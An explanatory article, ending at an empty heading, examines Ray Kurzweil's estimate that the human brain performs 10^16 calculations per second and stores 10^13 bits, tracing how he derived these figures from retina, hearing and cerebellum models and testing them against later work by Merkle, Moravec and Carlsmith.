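# Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 calculations per second for the human brain, and the forecasts built on it

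## What is the 10^16 figure, and what was it used to predict?

The figure of 10^16 (ten million billion) calculations per second is Ray Kurzweil's estimate of the computing speed a machine would need to do what a human brain does. Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, published it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) together with an estimate of the brain's working memory, 10^13 bits, which is a little over one terabyte, or about what many laptops hold. He compared both figures with charts of how quickly computers were becoming faster and cheaper. He concluded that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and that the Singularity, his term for a profound expansion of human intelligence as people merge with their machines, would come in 2045.

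### Kurzweil and his books

Kurzweil earned a degree in computer science and literature from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1970, according to Lemelson-MIT's *Raymond Kurzweil*, and received the US National Medal of Technology in 1999. Much of his work as an inventor was on machines that recognize patterns. His companies developed software that reads printed text for blind people, the first commercial large-vocabulary speech recognition program, and a music synthesizer that could imitate a grand piano. He later spent thirteen years at Google, first as a director of engineering and then as a principal researcher, according to Simon & Schuster's author page, *Ray Kurzweil*.

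Kurzweil came to forecasting through inventing. In *The Singularity*, a talk from about 2001, he explained that most inventors fail because of bad timing. Their devices work, but the conditions that would let them sell are not yet in place. He therefore began to model technological trends mathematically so that he could design products for the world in which they would appear. He then extended the models further into the future than any product required.

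- *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) already had a personal computer matching the brain around 2020 and machines routinely passing for human in conversation by 2029.
- *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), an essay, argues for the thesis behind the charts: information technologies improve exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next.
- *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) contains the 10^16 estimate in the form that most people cite, and the date 2045.
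- *How to Create a Mind* (2012) offers a theory of how the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, recognizes patterns.
- *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) repeats the dates 2029 and 2045.

Kurzweil had made a less exact forecast before any of these, in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990). As he recalled in the talk, the book predicted that machines would match human intelligence between 2020 and 2050.

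### The forecast in four steps

Reduced to its outline, the argument of the 2005 book runs as follows.

1. A human brain is equivalent to 10^16 calculations per second. Kurzweil scaled up from models of the retina, the hearing system and the cerebellum, which gave him 10^14 to 10^15, and chose a higher figure to be cautious.
2. A thousand dollars buys that much computing at some point between 2020 and 2025. Supercomputers, which cost millions, get there around 2010.
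3. The software takes about a decade longer than the hardware. Researchers scan the brain, work out what its regions do and write programs that do the same, and by 2029 a machine has human-level intelligence.
4. Computers go on improving after they have matched one brain. Their combined capacity overtakes that of all human brains, and by 2045 it has grown so far beyond them that Kurzweil speaks of a Singularity.

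Kurzweil gives 2020, 2023 and 2025 for the second step in different parts of the book, partly because he sometimes counts on specialized chips and on borrowing idle computers over the Internet. By the third step, hardware would have had time to far exceed the brain's capacity. A timeline of his forecasts in Computerwoche, a German computing weekly, has $1,000 buying one brain's worth of calculation in 2020 and a thousand times as much in 2030. So the machine of 2029 would have computing power to spare, and the obstacle before then would be not knowing how to program it.

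Kurzweil's test for human-level intelligence is a version of the one that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A committee of experts questions a hidden correspondent about love, current events, mathematics, philosophy and the correspondent's own life. A machine passes if the experts cannot tell whether its answers come from a person or a computer. Kurzweil thinks no collection of tricks could get a machine through a properly designed test. It would need intelligence at a fully human level, which for him includes humour and responding suitably to emotion as well as reasoning.

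The word "Singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which some quantity grows beyond any finite limit. In Kurzweil's forecast, growth stays finite but becomes so steep that it looks like a break in history to people who have not enhanced their own minds. Other writers had used the word before him, including the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 paper used it chiefly to mean the arrival of beings with greater than human intelligence. Kurzweil emphasizes a merger of humans and machines, with most human thinking eventually taking place in the nonbiological part of a combined mind. He dates the Singularity by the amount of computation available.

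### What the units mean

Kurzweil usually measures speed in calculations per second (cps), but he never says exactly what one calculation is. In some passages it is a computer instruction, in others an arithmetic operation, and in others a small part of the work of modelling one event at a synapse, the junction through which one nerve cell influences another.

Engineers use stricter units. MIPS stands for millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one basic command to a processor, such as fetching a number from memory or comparing two numbers. FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second, and counts arithmetic operations, such as addition and multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and for very large or small quantities. People who build supercomputers and AI systems generally quote FLOP/s. No fixed rate converts MIPS into FLOP/s, because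 some instructions only move data, while others, on suitable processors, perform many arithmetic operations at once.

Kurzweil treats one calculation as equal to one computer instruction or one floating-point operation. He counts the 10^15 floating-point operations per second that IBM planned for a supercomputer as 10^15 calculations per second (cps), and he uses an estimate of the retina's work in computer instructions alongside other estimates in cps. At this rate, 10^16 cps equals ten billion MIPS (million instructions per second), or 10 petaFLOP/s (10^16 floating-point operations per second). His estimate makes the brain five million times faster than the $2,000 personal computer he owned in 2004, which ran at about 2,000 MIPS.

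For numbers this large, Kurzweil aims only for the right order of magnitude, meaning the nearest power of ten. In his 2001 talk, he put the brain at 20 million billion (2 × 10^16) calculations per second, twice the figure in the book. The two estimates agree to the nearest power of ten, because 2 × 10^16 is closer to 10^16 than to 10^17.

The estimate also depends on how much detail the simulation copies. A functional simulation reproduces what a part of the brain does without modelling its individual cells. Kurzweil compares this to devices that take over one job of the pancreas. They measure blood sugar and release insulin when needed, and their designers see no reason to imitate each of the organ's cells. A neuron-level simulation models every nerve cell and connection, which requires much more computation.

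| | Functional simulation | Neuron-level simulation |
|---|---|---|
| What it copies | The work that each brain region does | Each neuron and its connections |
| Speed | 10^16 cps | About 10^19 cps |
| Memory | 10^13 bits | About 10^18 bits |
| What Kurzweil wants it for | Intelligence of a general human kind | "Uploading" one particular person, with memories and personality |

Kurzweil's forecasts for 2029 and 2045 use his figures for simulating the brain's function. He regards 10^19 calculations per second as an upper bound that only uploading a mind would require.

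### Price-performance and doubling

Kurzweil tracks price-performance, the computing speed that $1,000 buys after adjusting for inflation, because the speed of a computer that only a government can afford says little about when brain-scale computing will be common. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, writes this quantity as "cps/$1K". By his reckoning, it took from 1900 to 1990 for $1,000 to buy one MIPS.

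Something grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. A convenient measure of its pace is the doubling time, which is how long it takes to become twice as large. Suppose $1,000 buys one unit of speed today and the doubling time is one year. The same money then buys two units after one year, four after two years, and 1,024 after ten. Ten doublings therefore multiply the speed by about a thousand, or three orders of magnitude. If the doubling time were two years, there would be only five doublings in ten years, and $1,000 would buy 32 units. Forecasts of this type are therefore very sensitive to the doubling time.

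Kurzweil believes that the doubling time of computing is getting shorter. In a Scientific American article, *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he put it at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years from then until 1966, and one year by the time he was writing. He calls this double exponential growth, meaning exponential growth whose rate is itself growing exponentially. Computing would then multiply by a larger factor each decade, rather than by the same factor as in ordinary exponential growth.

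### Why estimate a brain in computer units?

The estimate of 10^16 calculations per second is used to forecast when computers will match the brain's processing speed. Forecasters have a century-long record of computer speed per dollar, which they can extend into the future. They have no such record of machine intelligence, because for most of that century there was little of it to measure and no agreed scale to measure it on. If the brain's work can be expressed in the same unit as computer speed, forecasters can mark it as a level on the chart and look for the year in which the rising curve crosses it.

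Kurzweil's argument rests on a philosophical assumption, which he states openly, that something other than living tissue could carry out thinking. If so, the brain is proof that some finite amount of computation is enough for human intelligence. The figure of 10^16 calculations per second is his estimate of that amount.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University whose work supplied one of Kurzweil's three regional estimates, used a brain figure to explain why artificial intelligence had disappointed for so long. He argued in 1997 that after half a century, computers had only just reached the level of insects. He thought researchers who believed human-level machines were centuries away were judging by what their programs could do on extremely weak hardware. The computing power available to them had been doubling every year since 1990, and old ideas that had failed on slow machines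 were starting to work.

Kurzweil acknowledges that brain-scale hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" for intelligence, in a passage from his 2005 book quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. In his 2001 talk, he said that many observers already accepted the hardware forecast, and that the controversial part was the software, without which a computer would be only "an extremely fast calculator".

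### Two dates, two arguments

Kurzweil derives the years 2029 and 2045 in different ways, so the later date is not simply a continuation of the earlier one, though the two usually appear together.

Kurzweil forecasts that a computer will pass the Turing test in 2029. His curves show sufficient hardware becoming cheap several years earlier, so the date depends on how soon scientists understand the brain well enough to write software that works the way it does. He expects effective models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and allows a few more years for a computer to pass the test. If brain research went more slowly, a computer would pass the test later, even if all his forecasts about chips came true.

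For his 2045 forecast, Kurzweil compares the computing capacity of machines with that of all human brains. He rounds humanity to ten billion people, which at 10^16 cps each gives 10^26 cps, and picks the time when the computing capacity the world builds in one year would be about a billion times greater. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, reconstructs this argument in eight steps and notes that Kurzweil leaves out software. In this forecast, the human total is proportional to the brain estimate, so raising the estimate a thousandfold would raise the total a thousandfold.

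Both arguments use the estimate of 10^16 cps for a brain and extend the same hardware curves, so AI Impacts treats their justification as shared. But a machine could pass the Turing test in 2029 without anything in particular happening in 2045 as a result, and the world could build all the computing capacity that Kurzweil projects for the 2040s without knowing how to make it think.

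## How did Kurzweil arrive at 10^16 calculations per second and 10^13 bits?

Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed twice, by different methods. For *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied the number of connections between nerve cells by how often each can act, which gave 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. For *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he scaled up from models of small regions. The memory figure, 10^13 bits, comes from a separate estimate of how much a person knows.

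### The 1999 count of connections

The brain processes information in nerve cells, or neurons, and each neuron sends signals to many others. Kurzweil's first estimate multiplied three round numbers:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second at each connection = 2 × 10^16 cps

Anatomists estimate the numbers of neurons and connections by counting them in tissue samples. The figure of 200 calculations per second for each connection combines a fact about nerve cells with a judgement about computers. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil says a connection needs about five milliseconds to reset after passing a signal, so it can pass at most 200 signals per second. He counted each signal as one calculation. Whether that is right depends on how much work a computer must do to imitate a signal, and therefore on how faithful the imitation has to be, so measuring the brain more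 carefully would not settle it. If each signal took ten computer instructions to imitate, the total would be 2 × 10^17.

In his talk from about 2001, Kurzweil still relied on this picture of the brain. He said that its electrochemical signalling is ten million times slower than electronics, but that it makes up for this because a hundred trillion connections compute at the same time. His total for the human race, 10^26 calculations per second for ten billion minds, already rounded the result down to 10^16 per brain.

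### Scaling up from one region

In chapter 3 of the 2005 book, Kurzweil bases his main estimate on functional simulation. Suppose a program needs 10^10 cps to do a brain region's job as well as the region does. If the region makes up a thousandth of the brain, the whole brain should need a thousand times as much, or 10^13 cps.

Kurzweil expects a program of this kind to save a great deal of computing because he thinks most of a neuron's complexity serves to keep the cell alive and has little to do with processing information.

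The method requires a brain region that scientists understand well enough to write a program that does the same job. It also assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computation for its size as that region does. Kurzweil's three examples come from sight, hearing and the control of movement, where researchers can specify the inputs and correct outputs fairly precisely. None comes from the parts of the brain that handle language or reasoning.

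Kurzweil writes that he would not want to rely on any one of these calculations, but he is persuaded because the estimates from different brain regions are close to one another.

### The retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the oldest of the three estimates, which Kurzweil took from Moravec's 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*.

The retina is the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Most of it is cells that respond to light, but a thin sheet of circuitry begins to process the image by detecting motion and edges, where light meets dark. The optic nerve carries the results to the rest of the brain through about a million fibres, one for each small region of the image. Moravec called the retina a Rosetta stone because engineers had written programs that did the same job for robots, so he could compare nerve tissue directly with computer instructions.

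1. The retina covers about a million image regions and makes about 10 detections per second in each, for a total of 10^7 detections per second.
2. An efficient robot-vision program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The retina's processing circuitry weighs 0.02 grams and the brain weighs 1,500 grams, which is 75,000 times as much.
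4. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 75,000 gives 75 million MIPS. Moravec rounded this to 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The number of fibres in the optic nerve and the weight of the brain are measurements, but the figure of 100 instructions comes from Moravec's long experience of programming robots to see. Neither he nor Kurzweil describes an experiment comparing how a program and a retina processed the same images. Kurzweil acknowledges in a note that Moravec developed his techniques without reference to biology, and that people noticed the similarity to the retina only afterwards. Kurzweil argues that this does not matter for a functional estimate, since the programs achieve what the retina achieves. He also discloses that he had invested in Moravec's robotics company, Seegrid, and sat on its board.

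The method of scaling up from the retina to the whole brain affects the answer more than the count of instructions does. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his estimate for the brain changed. In the early 1970s, while working on stereoscopic vision with a mainframe that was far too slow for it, he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and arrived at about 10^12 operations per second. In the mid-1980s he estimated that the retina did the equivalent of 10^9 operations per second and scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave 10^13 for the brain. In the 1990s he kept the same retina estimate but scaled up by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14.

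The estimate also depends on how much of the retina is counted. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, a chapter of his book on robots, Moravec (1998) compared the brain with the whole retina, which he described as less than a centimetre square. He calculated that the brain was about 100,000 times as large. A year later he took the retina to be two centimetres wide but counted only the fifth of its thickness that processes images. If he had counted the full thickness of this wider retina, the brain would have been about 15,000 times as heavy, and the estimate would have been about 1.5 × 10^13.

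In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), which Kurzweil republished on his website the following year, Moravec called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". He divided his total of 10^14 instructions per second among 10^11 neurons, which gave each neuron 1,000 instructions per second. He thought this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. His total assumed very efficient programs that imitate the combined effect of about a thousand neurons at a time.

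Moravec had one informal check on the result. On his scale, the personal computers of 1999 could match an insect's nervous system but not a goldfish's brain, and he found that robots did behave like insects on simple tasks. Many factory vehicles, for example, followed guide wires under the floor, much as ants follow a scent trail and lose their way when something interrupts it. The comparison suggests that his scale was not wildly wrong at the bottom end, but it is much weaker evidence about human brains, which on the same scale are about a million times more powerful than those computers.

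### Locating sounds

Kurzweil's second estimate comes from Lloyd Watts, the founder of Audience, a company that used models of human hearing to process sound. Kurzweil discloses in a note that he was an adviser to the company.

People can tell where a sound is coming from partly because it reaches the nearer ear slightly before the other one. Watts's software measured the same delay between two microphones. According to his 2003 patent application, the software splits each microphone's signal into frequency channels, matches a feature in one microphone's channel with the corresponding feature from the other microphone, and compares when the two occurred. Together with cues from pitch and speech, the delay helps separate one voice from other sounds, which is useful in teleconferencing.

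Watts estimated that a computer would need 10^11 cps to locate sounds as well as a person does. Kurzweil writes that the regions of the auditory cortex responsible for this contain at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons. He therefore multiplied by 1,000:

10^11 cps × 1,000 = 10^14 cps

Because of the words "at least", 10^14 cps is the upper limit of an estimate from these two inputs. If the regions held 1 percent of the brain's neurons, the estimate would be only 10^13 cps.

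Watts (2012), in *Reverse-Engineering the Human Auditory Pathway*, said that by 2003 he and his colleagues had computer models of the processing in the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear, and in the auditory brainstem. These models ran in real time at nearly biological resolution, but each ran in isolation, and a model of the whole system was still a plan. Watts (2007), in *Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience*, said he had argued in 2003 that scientists had enough knowledge and computing power to begin building a machine that could hear like a human being. The 10^11 cps figure is therefore a forecast of what human-level performance would require. It is about a hundred times the speed Kurzweil gives for a personal computer of the time, and he cites no published test to support it.

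By 2007, the later work had led to products that used two microphones to reduce noise in mobile phone calls, and by 2010 to a viable business. Watts (2010), in *Real-time, high-resolution simulation of the auditory pathway*, reported real-time simulations of major portions of the pathway. These results are good evidence that engineers can copy what part of the brain does and get something useful, which is the principle Kurzweil needed.

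The 0.1 percent may also be the wrong figure to scale by. Kurzweil scales up by the share of neurons in the auditory cortex, but the structures that Watts lists in 2010 (the cochlea, the cochlear nucleus, the superior olivary complex and the inferior colliculus) all process sound before it reaches the cortex. The superior olivary complex, for example, is where the brain first compares the arrival times of sound at the two ears. If the 10^11 cps covers work that the brain does mostly below the cortex, Kurzweil has divided the computation done by one set of structures by the share of neurons in a different one.

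### The cerebellum

The third estimate concerns the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to time and coordinate movements. It contains more than half of the brain's neurons, and its wiring repeats one basic pattern billions of times. Kurzweil writes that a simulation at the University of Texas represented a region of 10^4 neurons and required about 10^8 cps. That is 10^4 cps for each neuron, which he extended to the whole brain:

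10^4 cps per neuron × 10^11 neurons = 10^15 cps

Chapter 4 of the book describes the simulation, which Javier Medina, Michael Mauk and their colleagues built. It had a little over 10,000 neurons and 300,000 synapses, and included all the main cell types in the cerebellum. The researchers used it to reproduce a standard learning experiment, in which a person or animal hears a tone and then feels a puff of air on the eye, and after enough repetitions closes the eyelid at the tone alone. After the researchers adjusted the model's settings, it learned and unlearned the response roughly as people and animals do. When they removed parts of the network, the results resembled those from rabbits with a damaged cerebellum.

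This is the only one of Kurzweil's three examples in which he describes researchers comparing the model's behaviour with that of living creatures. But the model simulated individual neurons, though in simplified form, so it does not fit his own definition of functional simulation. A program that learned to time a blink without imitating neurons might have needed much less than 10^8 cps.

The model's neurons also had only about 30 synapses each, while Kurzweil assumes an average of 1,000 for the brain. If he had scaled up by the number of connections instead of neurons, his estimate from the same simulation would have been about 3 × 10^16 cps.

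| Region | Speed needed for the region | How Kurzweil's figure scales it up | Whole brain | Speed per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina (Moravec) | 10^9 cps | By weight, × 75,000 | 10^14 cps | 10^3 cps |
| Sound localization (Watts) | 10^11 cps | By share of neurons, × 1,000 | 10^14 cps | 10^3 cps |
| Part of the cerebellum (Texas) | 10^8 cps | By number of neurons, × 10^7 | 10^15 cps | 10^4 cps |

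The last column divides each total by 10^11 neurons. The functional estimates allow each neuron only 1,000 to 10,000 calculations per second, or one to ten for each of its thousand connections.

### From 10^15 to 10^16

Kurzweil regards the closeness of the three results as confirmation that the method works and that the estimates are in the right range. He then adopts 10^16 cps for the rest of the book, explaining that the reverse engineering of the brain was still at an early stage. (Reverse engineering means working out how something operates by studying it.)

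Kurzweil therefore chose 10^16 as a safety margin, and no calculation in this part of the chapter produces it. It is ten times the cerebellum estimate and a hundred times the other two. He does not explain why he raised the figure by this much.

Kurzweil calls 10^16 "more conservative" because a higher requirement makes his forecasts later. When his book came out in 2005, IBM was building Blue Gene/L, a supercomputer whose planned speed of 3.6 × 10^14 cps exceeded both Moravec's and Watts's lower estimates for the human brain. He reckoned that even a thousandfold error would delay the Singularity by only about eight years.

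Raising the estimate to 10^16 also brought it back to within a factor of two of his 1999 figure, though he does not give this as a reason in the chapter. A few lines later, he reuses the old multiplication of neurons, connections and signals as a step towards a much larger number.

### Simulating every neuron

Kurzweil reserves his larger estimate, 10^19 cps, for uploading a particular person, which he thinks may require modeling individual neurons and even their parts.

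He begins with 10^11 neurons and 10^3 connections for each, which makes 10^14 connections. With a reset time of five milliseconds, each connection can act 200 times per second. The exact product is 2 × 10^16 events per second, which he calls synaptic transactions and rounds to 10^16. In 1999, he had counted each of these events as one calculation and taken the total as his estimate for the brain. In 2005 he allows 10^3 calculations for each event:

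10^16 transactions per second × 10^3 calculations per transaction = 10^19 cps

In the book's appendix, he repeats the calculation with 100 transactions per second at each connection, half the rate that a five-millisecond reset time allows. This gives exactly 10^19, whereas the main text's figures would give 2 × 10^19 without rounding. He does not comment on the change, which does not affect the nearest power of ten.

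The thousand calculations per transaction are the least certain part of the estimate. They allow for the complicated interactions between signals in a neuron's branches before the cell responds. An upload would have to reproduce these interactions, which a simple sum of the incoming signals would miss. Kurzweil based the number on a review of existing neuron models, including work at the University of Pennsylvania on a detailed simulation of a small piece of the visual cortex. He also quotes a private message from Tomaso Poggio, a researcher on computation in the brain, who wrote that on one view a neuron resembles a chip with the equivalent of thousands of logic gates. Kurzweil concluded that a thousand was a reasonable upper bound, though he added that most simulations used considerably fewer calculations.

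Another reason the result is an upper bound is that the multiplication treats every connection in the brain as passing signals at its full rate all the time.

In this estimate, Kurzweil allots 10^8 cps to each neuron, as much as he gives for the entire Texas model of 10,000 neurons. Both figures are for simulations that model individual neurons, but the computation per neuron differs by a factor of 10,000. The Texas researchers used simpler neurons with far fewer connections, which were enough to reproduce how an eyelid response develops. Kurzweil's higher figure allows for everything that might matter in copying a person.

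Elsewhere in the book, he sometimes gives results for both estimates. He calculates, for example, that a one-inch cube of carbon nanotube circuits, a technology then at an early stage, could perform 10^24 cps. Such a cube would equal 100 million human brains by the functional estimate and 100,000 by the neuron-level estimate.

### Memory: from chunks of knowledge to 10^13 bits

Kurzweil also estimated the brain's memory, since a machine that matched the brain would need to store what a person knows. As with speed, he gave a lower figure for reproducing the brain's function and a higher one for copying it in detail. He measured functional memory in "chunks". Each chunk is either a pattern, such as a face, or a piece of specific knowledge.

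He starts from the claim that an expert in almost any field has mastered about 100,000 chunks, and he gives three examples. A world-class chess player knows about 100,000 board positions. Shakespeare used 29,000 words, but with close to 100,000 meanings between them. Programmers who had tried to put medical knowledge into computers found that a human specialist can master about 100,000 concepts. The rest of the derivation is short:

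1. Professional knowledge may be as little as 1 percent of everything a person knows, so the total is 100 times 10^5, or 10^7 chunks.
2. A computer needs about 10^6 bits to store one chunk.
3. Multiplying 10^7 chunks by 10^6 bits gives 10^13 bits.

Scholars can count Shakespeare's vocabulary. The figures for chess and medicine are estimates, but they refer to people whose knowledge someone had tried to catalogue. The 1 percent, which is professional knowledge's share of everything a person knows, is Kurzweil's own judgement. He offers no evidence for it, though his wording, "as little as", suggests that he chose a low share to avoid underestimating the brain's total. If the share were 10 percent, the total would fall to 10^12 bits.

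The 10^6 bits per chunk are also Kurzweil's judgement, based on his experience of designing systems that store knowledge, some as explicit rules and others as learned patterns. A million bits would hold about 20,000 words of plain text, far more than is needed to record a chess position or the meaning of a word. A face, or the feel of riding a bicycle, might need more room. The figure has to serve as an average for all of them, and Kurzweil does not show how he arrived at it.

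For the detailed copy, Kurzweil again counts connections, allowing 10^4 bits for each one to record what it links and the concentrations of its neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals across a synapse. With 10^14 connections, the total is 10^18 bits, 100,000 times the functional figure. The number of connections is the same anatomical estimate as before, but the 10^4 bits are again a judgement, for which he cites no study.

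Kurzweil estimates that the human genome's instructions for building a brain contain no more than about 10^9 bits, a billionth of the connection-level estimate for an adult brain. He attributes the difference to the way the brain organizes itself in response to a person's surroundings.

Moravec had made a similar count and reached a much lower total. He also placed most of the brain's memory in its synapses, but he assumed that each synapse could store only one byte, or 8 bits. He therefore estimated the brain's memory at 10^14 bytes, or 8 × 10^14 bits.

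| Estimate | What the memory holds | Bits for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, functional | 10^7 chunks of knowledge | 10^6 | 10^13 bits |
| Moravec | 10^14 synapses | 8 | About 10^15 bits |
| Kurzweil, connection by connection | 10^14 connections | 10^4 | 10^18 bits |

Moravec and Kurzweil agree on the number of connections, but Kurzweil's estimate of the information each connection holds is more than a thousand times Moravec's. That accounts for the whole difference between their connection-based totals.

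Moravec liked his memory estimate partly because it matched his speed estimate. He observed that computers had historically tended to have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, so they could run through their whole memory in about a second. His brain estimates have the same ratio, with 100 million megabytes and 100 million MIPS. A machine with Kurzweil's functional estimates of 10^16 cps and 10^13 bits would have roughly one eight-thousandth of the memory it would have under Moravec's ratio, and could run through all of it in about a ten-thousandth of a second. Part of the mismatch arises because Kurzweil added a safety margin to the speed his regional models gave him but did not similarly raise his memory estimate.

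## How well does 10^16 stand up as an estimate of the brain?

Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 cps falls within the range that later researchers consider plausible, though towards its upper end. The agreement between his three regional estimates is weaker evidence for it than he thought, because they share a method and could all be wrong in the same way. Counting the signals that pass between neurons gives better support, with a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. His memory figure of 10^13 bits is less well supported. Experiments on what people remember suggest a much smaller number, while measurements of synapses suggest a larger one.

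### Three estimates with one method

Kurzweil's estimates from the retina, hearing and the cerebellum could all be wrong for the same reason. Each scales up from a small region, so if the cortex needs much more computation for its size than these regions do, all three estimates are too low. Their agreement would be better evidence for 10^16 if they could have gone wrong in different ways.

Kurzweil also chose the examples himself, from the few regions that engineers had modelled, and he had business connections with the people who produced two of them. In 2012 he made another estimate, using his theory that the neocortex consists of pattern recognizers. He allowed 3,000 calculations per recognizer cycle and 100 cycles per second, and arrived at about 10^14 cps, which implies some 300 million recognizers. This matches his two lower estimates from 2005 but adds little support for them, because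 the inputs come from his own theory.

The estimates also use different units. The retina estimate counts computer instructions, while the cerebellum estimate counts the work of simulating nerve cells. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle compared several possible units. He estimated about 10^16 signals at synapses per second, but at most 10^14 additions per second of the kind he thought the retina performs. He found the difference unsurprising, because an addition seemed to him a more powerful operation than a single synaptic signal. Estimates of the same brain may therefore differ a hundredfold because they use different units, and estimates that agree may still be measuring different things.

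### The choice of scale factor

Merkle's retina estimate also shows how much depends on the scale factor, the number that converts a region's computation into a total for the brain. He began with the roughly one million fibres of the optic nerve. Each carries the output of a cell that typically compares the light at the centre of a small patch with the light around it. He assumed 100 additions for each comparison and 100 comparisons per second, which makes 10^10 additions per second for the whole retina.

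He then scaled up by the number of nerve cells. The retina has about 10^8, and the textbook he used gave the brain between 10^10 and 10^12. The brain therefore had 100 to 10,000 times as many nerve cells as the retina, so he estimated that it performed between 10^12 and 10^14 operations per second.

Moravec's estimate for the retina is 10^9 instructions per second, which he scales by weight to get about 10^14 for the brain. Scaling by the number of nerve cells, 10^8 in the retina and 10^11 in the brain, gives only 10^12. Neither method is clearly right. Scaling by weight counts supporting cells and long-distance wiring as though they computed as much as the retina's circuitry, while scaling by cell count equates a small retinal cell with a large cortical neuron that has thousands of connections.

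Joseph Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) summarizes his long investigation for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. He considered scaling by mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use, and found factors from 10^3 to 10^6.

| Estimate for the retina | Scale factor | Whole brain, operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 10^9 | Weight, 75,000 | About 10^14 |
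| Moravec, 10^9 | Nerve cells, 1,000 | 10^12 |
| Merkle, 10^10 | Nerve cells, 100 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Moravec, 10^9 | Carlsmith's full range, 10^3 to 10^6 | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Deep neural networks, 10^13 to 10^14 | Carlsmith's full range, 10^3 to 10^6 | 10^16 to 10^20 |

The last row uses a newer estimate of the computation done by the retina itself. Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, but the retina also anticipates where a moving object will go, signals when something expected fails to appear, and adapts to changes in lighting. Researchers have trained deep neural networks, programs made of many layers of simple adjustable units, to predict the signals the retina sends to the brain. Carlsmith estimated that such networks would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s to cover a whole retina, though he was very unsure.

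Those networks may use far more computation than the job requires. In a 2016 talk, the neuroscientist Markus Meister described a much simpler model, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through one fixed curve. Its predictions of how retinal cells would respond to a natural film had a correlation of 80 percent with the cells' real responses. A cell's responses to repeated showings of the film correlated with one another at only 85 to 90 percent, so a more elaborate model could explain little more. This result from a single film does not cover everything the retina does, but it makes the highest estimates in the table hard to accept as the amount of computation required.

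Kurzweil scaled up the University of Texas model of the cerebellum by neuron count. The cerebellum contains more than half of the brain's neurons, so more than half of his 10^15 cps is an estimate for the cerebellum itself. The rest depends on the assumption that a neuron in the cortex needs no more computation than one in the cerebellum. But most cerebellar neurons are tiny cells with only a handful of inputs, whereas cortical neurons commonly have thousands.

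If half of the brain's neurons each needed ten times as much computation as those in the Texas model, the total would rise from 10^15 to about 5 × 10^15 cps. If they needed a hundred times as much, it would rise to about 5 × 10^16. The model provides the least evidence about the cortex, which matters most to a forecast of human-level AI because it handles language and reasoning.

### Counting signals

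Kurzweil's older method, which multiplies connections by signals per second, does not extrapolate from one region, so it could provide a check, but one of his inputs was much too high. He assumed that every connection passes 200 signals per second, which is close to the maximum. On average, neurons send electrical pulses, or spikes, far less often.

The best evidence for this comes from the brain's energy supply. Carlsmith's full study, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), relied on calculations by Lennie (2003), who estimated that cortical neurons average 0.16 spikes per second. If they averaged 1.8, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and if they averaged 13, they would use more than the whole body does. Recordings from living brains often give higher rates, but researchers may be picking out the most active cells. By one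 estimate, more than 90 percent of neurons in part of a cat's visual cortex are nearly silent.

Merkle had used energy differently, to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. He assumed that 10 of the brain's 25 watts were available for useful computation and calculated that a nerve impulse uses about 5 × 10^-15 joules to travel one millimetre. That power could drive at most 2 × 10^15 of these one-millimetre steps per second. He inferred from how quickly people recognize images that a signal crosses about one synapse per millimetre, so the same limit applies to synaptic signals, and it is a tenth of Kurzweil's 1999 count.

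Carlsmith multiplied 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. He then had to decide how much arithmetic a computer would need for each one:

- The low figure is one operation. The computer adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron.
- The high figure is 100 operations. It leaves room for effects that unfold over time, including a model by Sarpeshkar (2010) in which the response to each signal takes 40 operations.

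The result is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought this range probably also covers the processes that determine when neurons fire and the changes by which the brain learns, though he considered learning a significant source of uncertainty.

With corrected firing rates, Kurzweil's figures of 10^14 connections and one calculation per signal would give only 10^13 to 10^14 cps. But the brain may have ten times as many synapses as he assumed, and each signal may need more than one calculation. His errors partly cancel, which helps explain why 10^16 remains within Carlsmith's range. The corrected rates also lower his estimate for uploading a person from 10^19 cps to between 10^16 and 10^18, assuming 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second and, as he did, a thousand calculations per signal.

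Carlsmith's range depends on the computer doing work at a synapse only when a signal arrives. Some simulations instead update every synapse at each time step. At a thousand steps per second, that takes 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, which must then be multiplied by the number of calculations in each update.

Many other writers have counted synaptic signals, and their totals range from about 10^12 to 10^17. Carlsmith warned that these estimates are strongly correlated. They differ mainly in their assumptions about synapses and firing rates, and if the basic approach is wrong, none of them is a good guide.

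### How much one neuron computes

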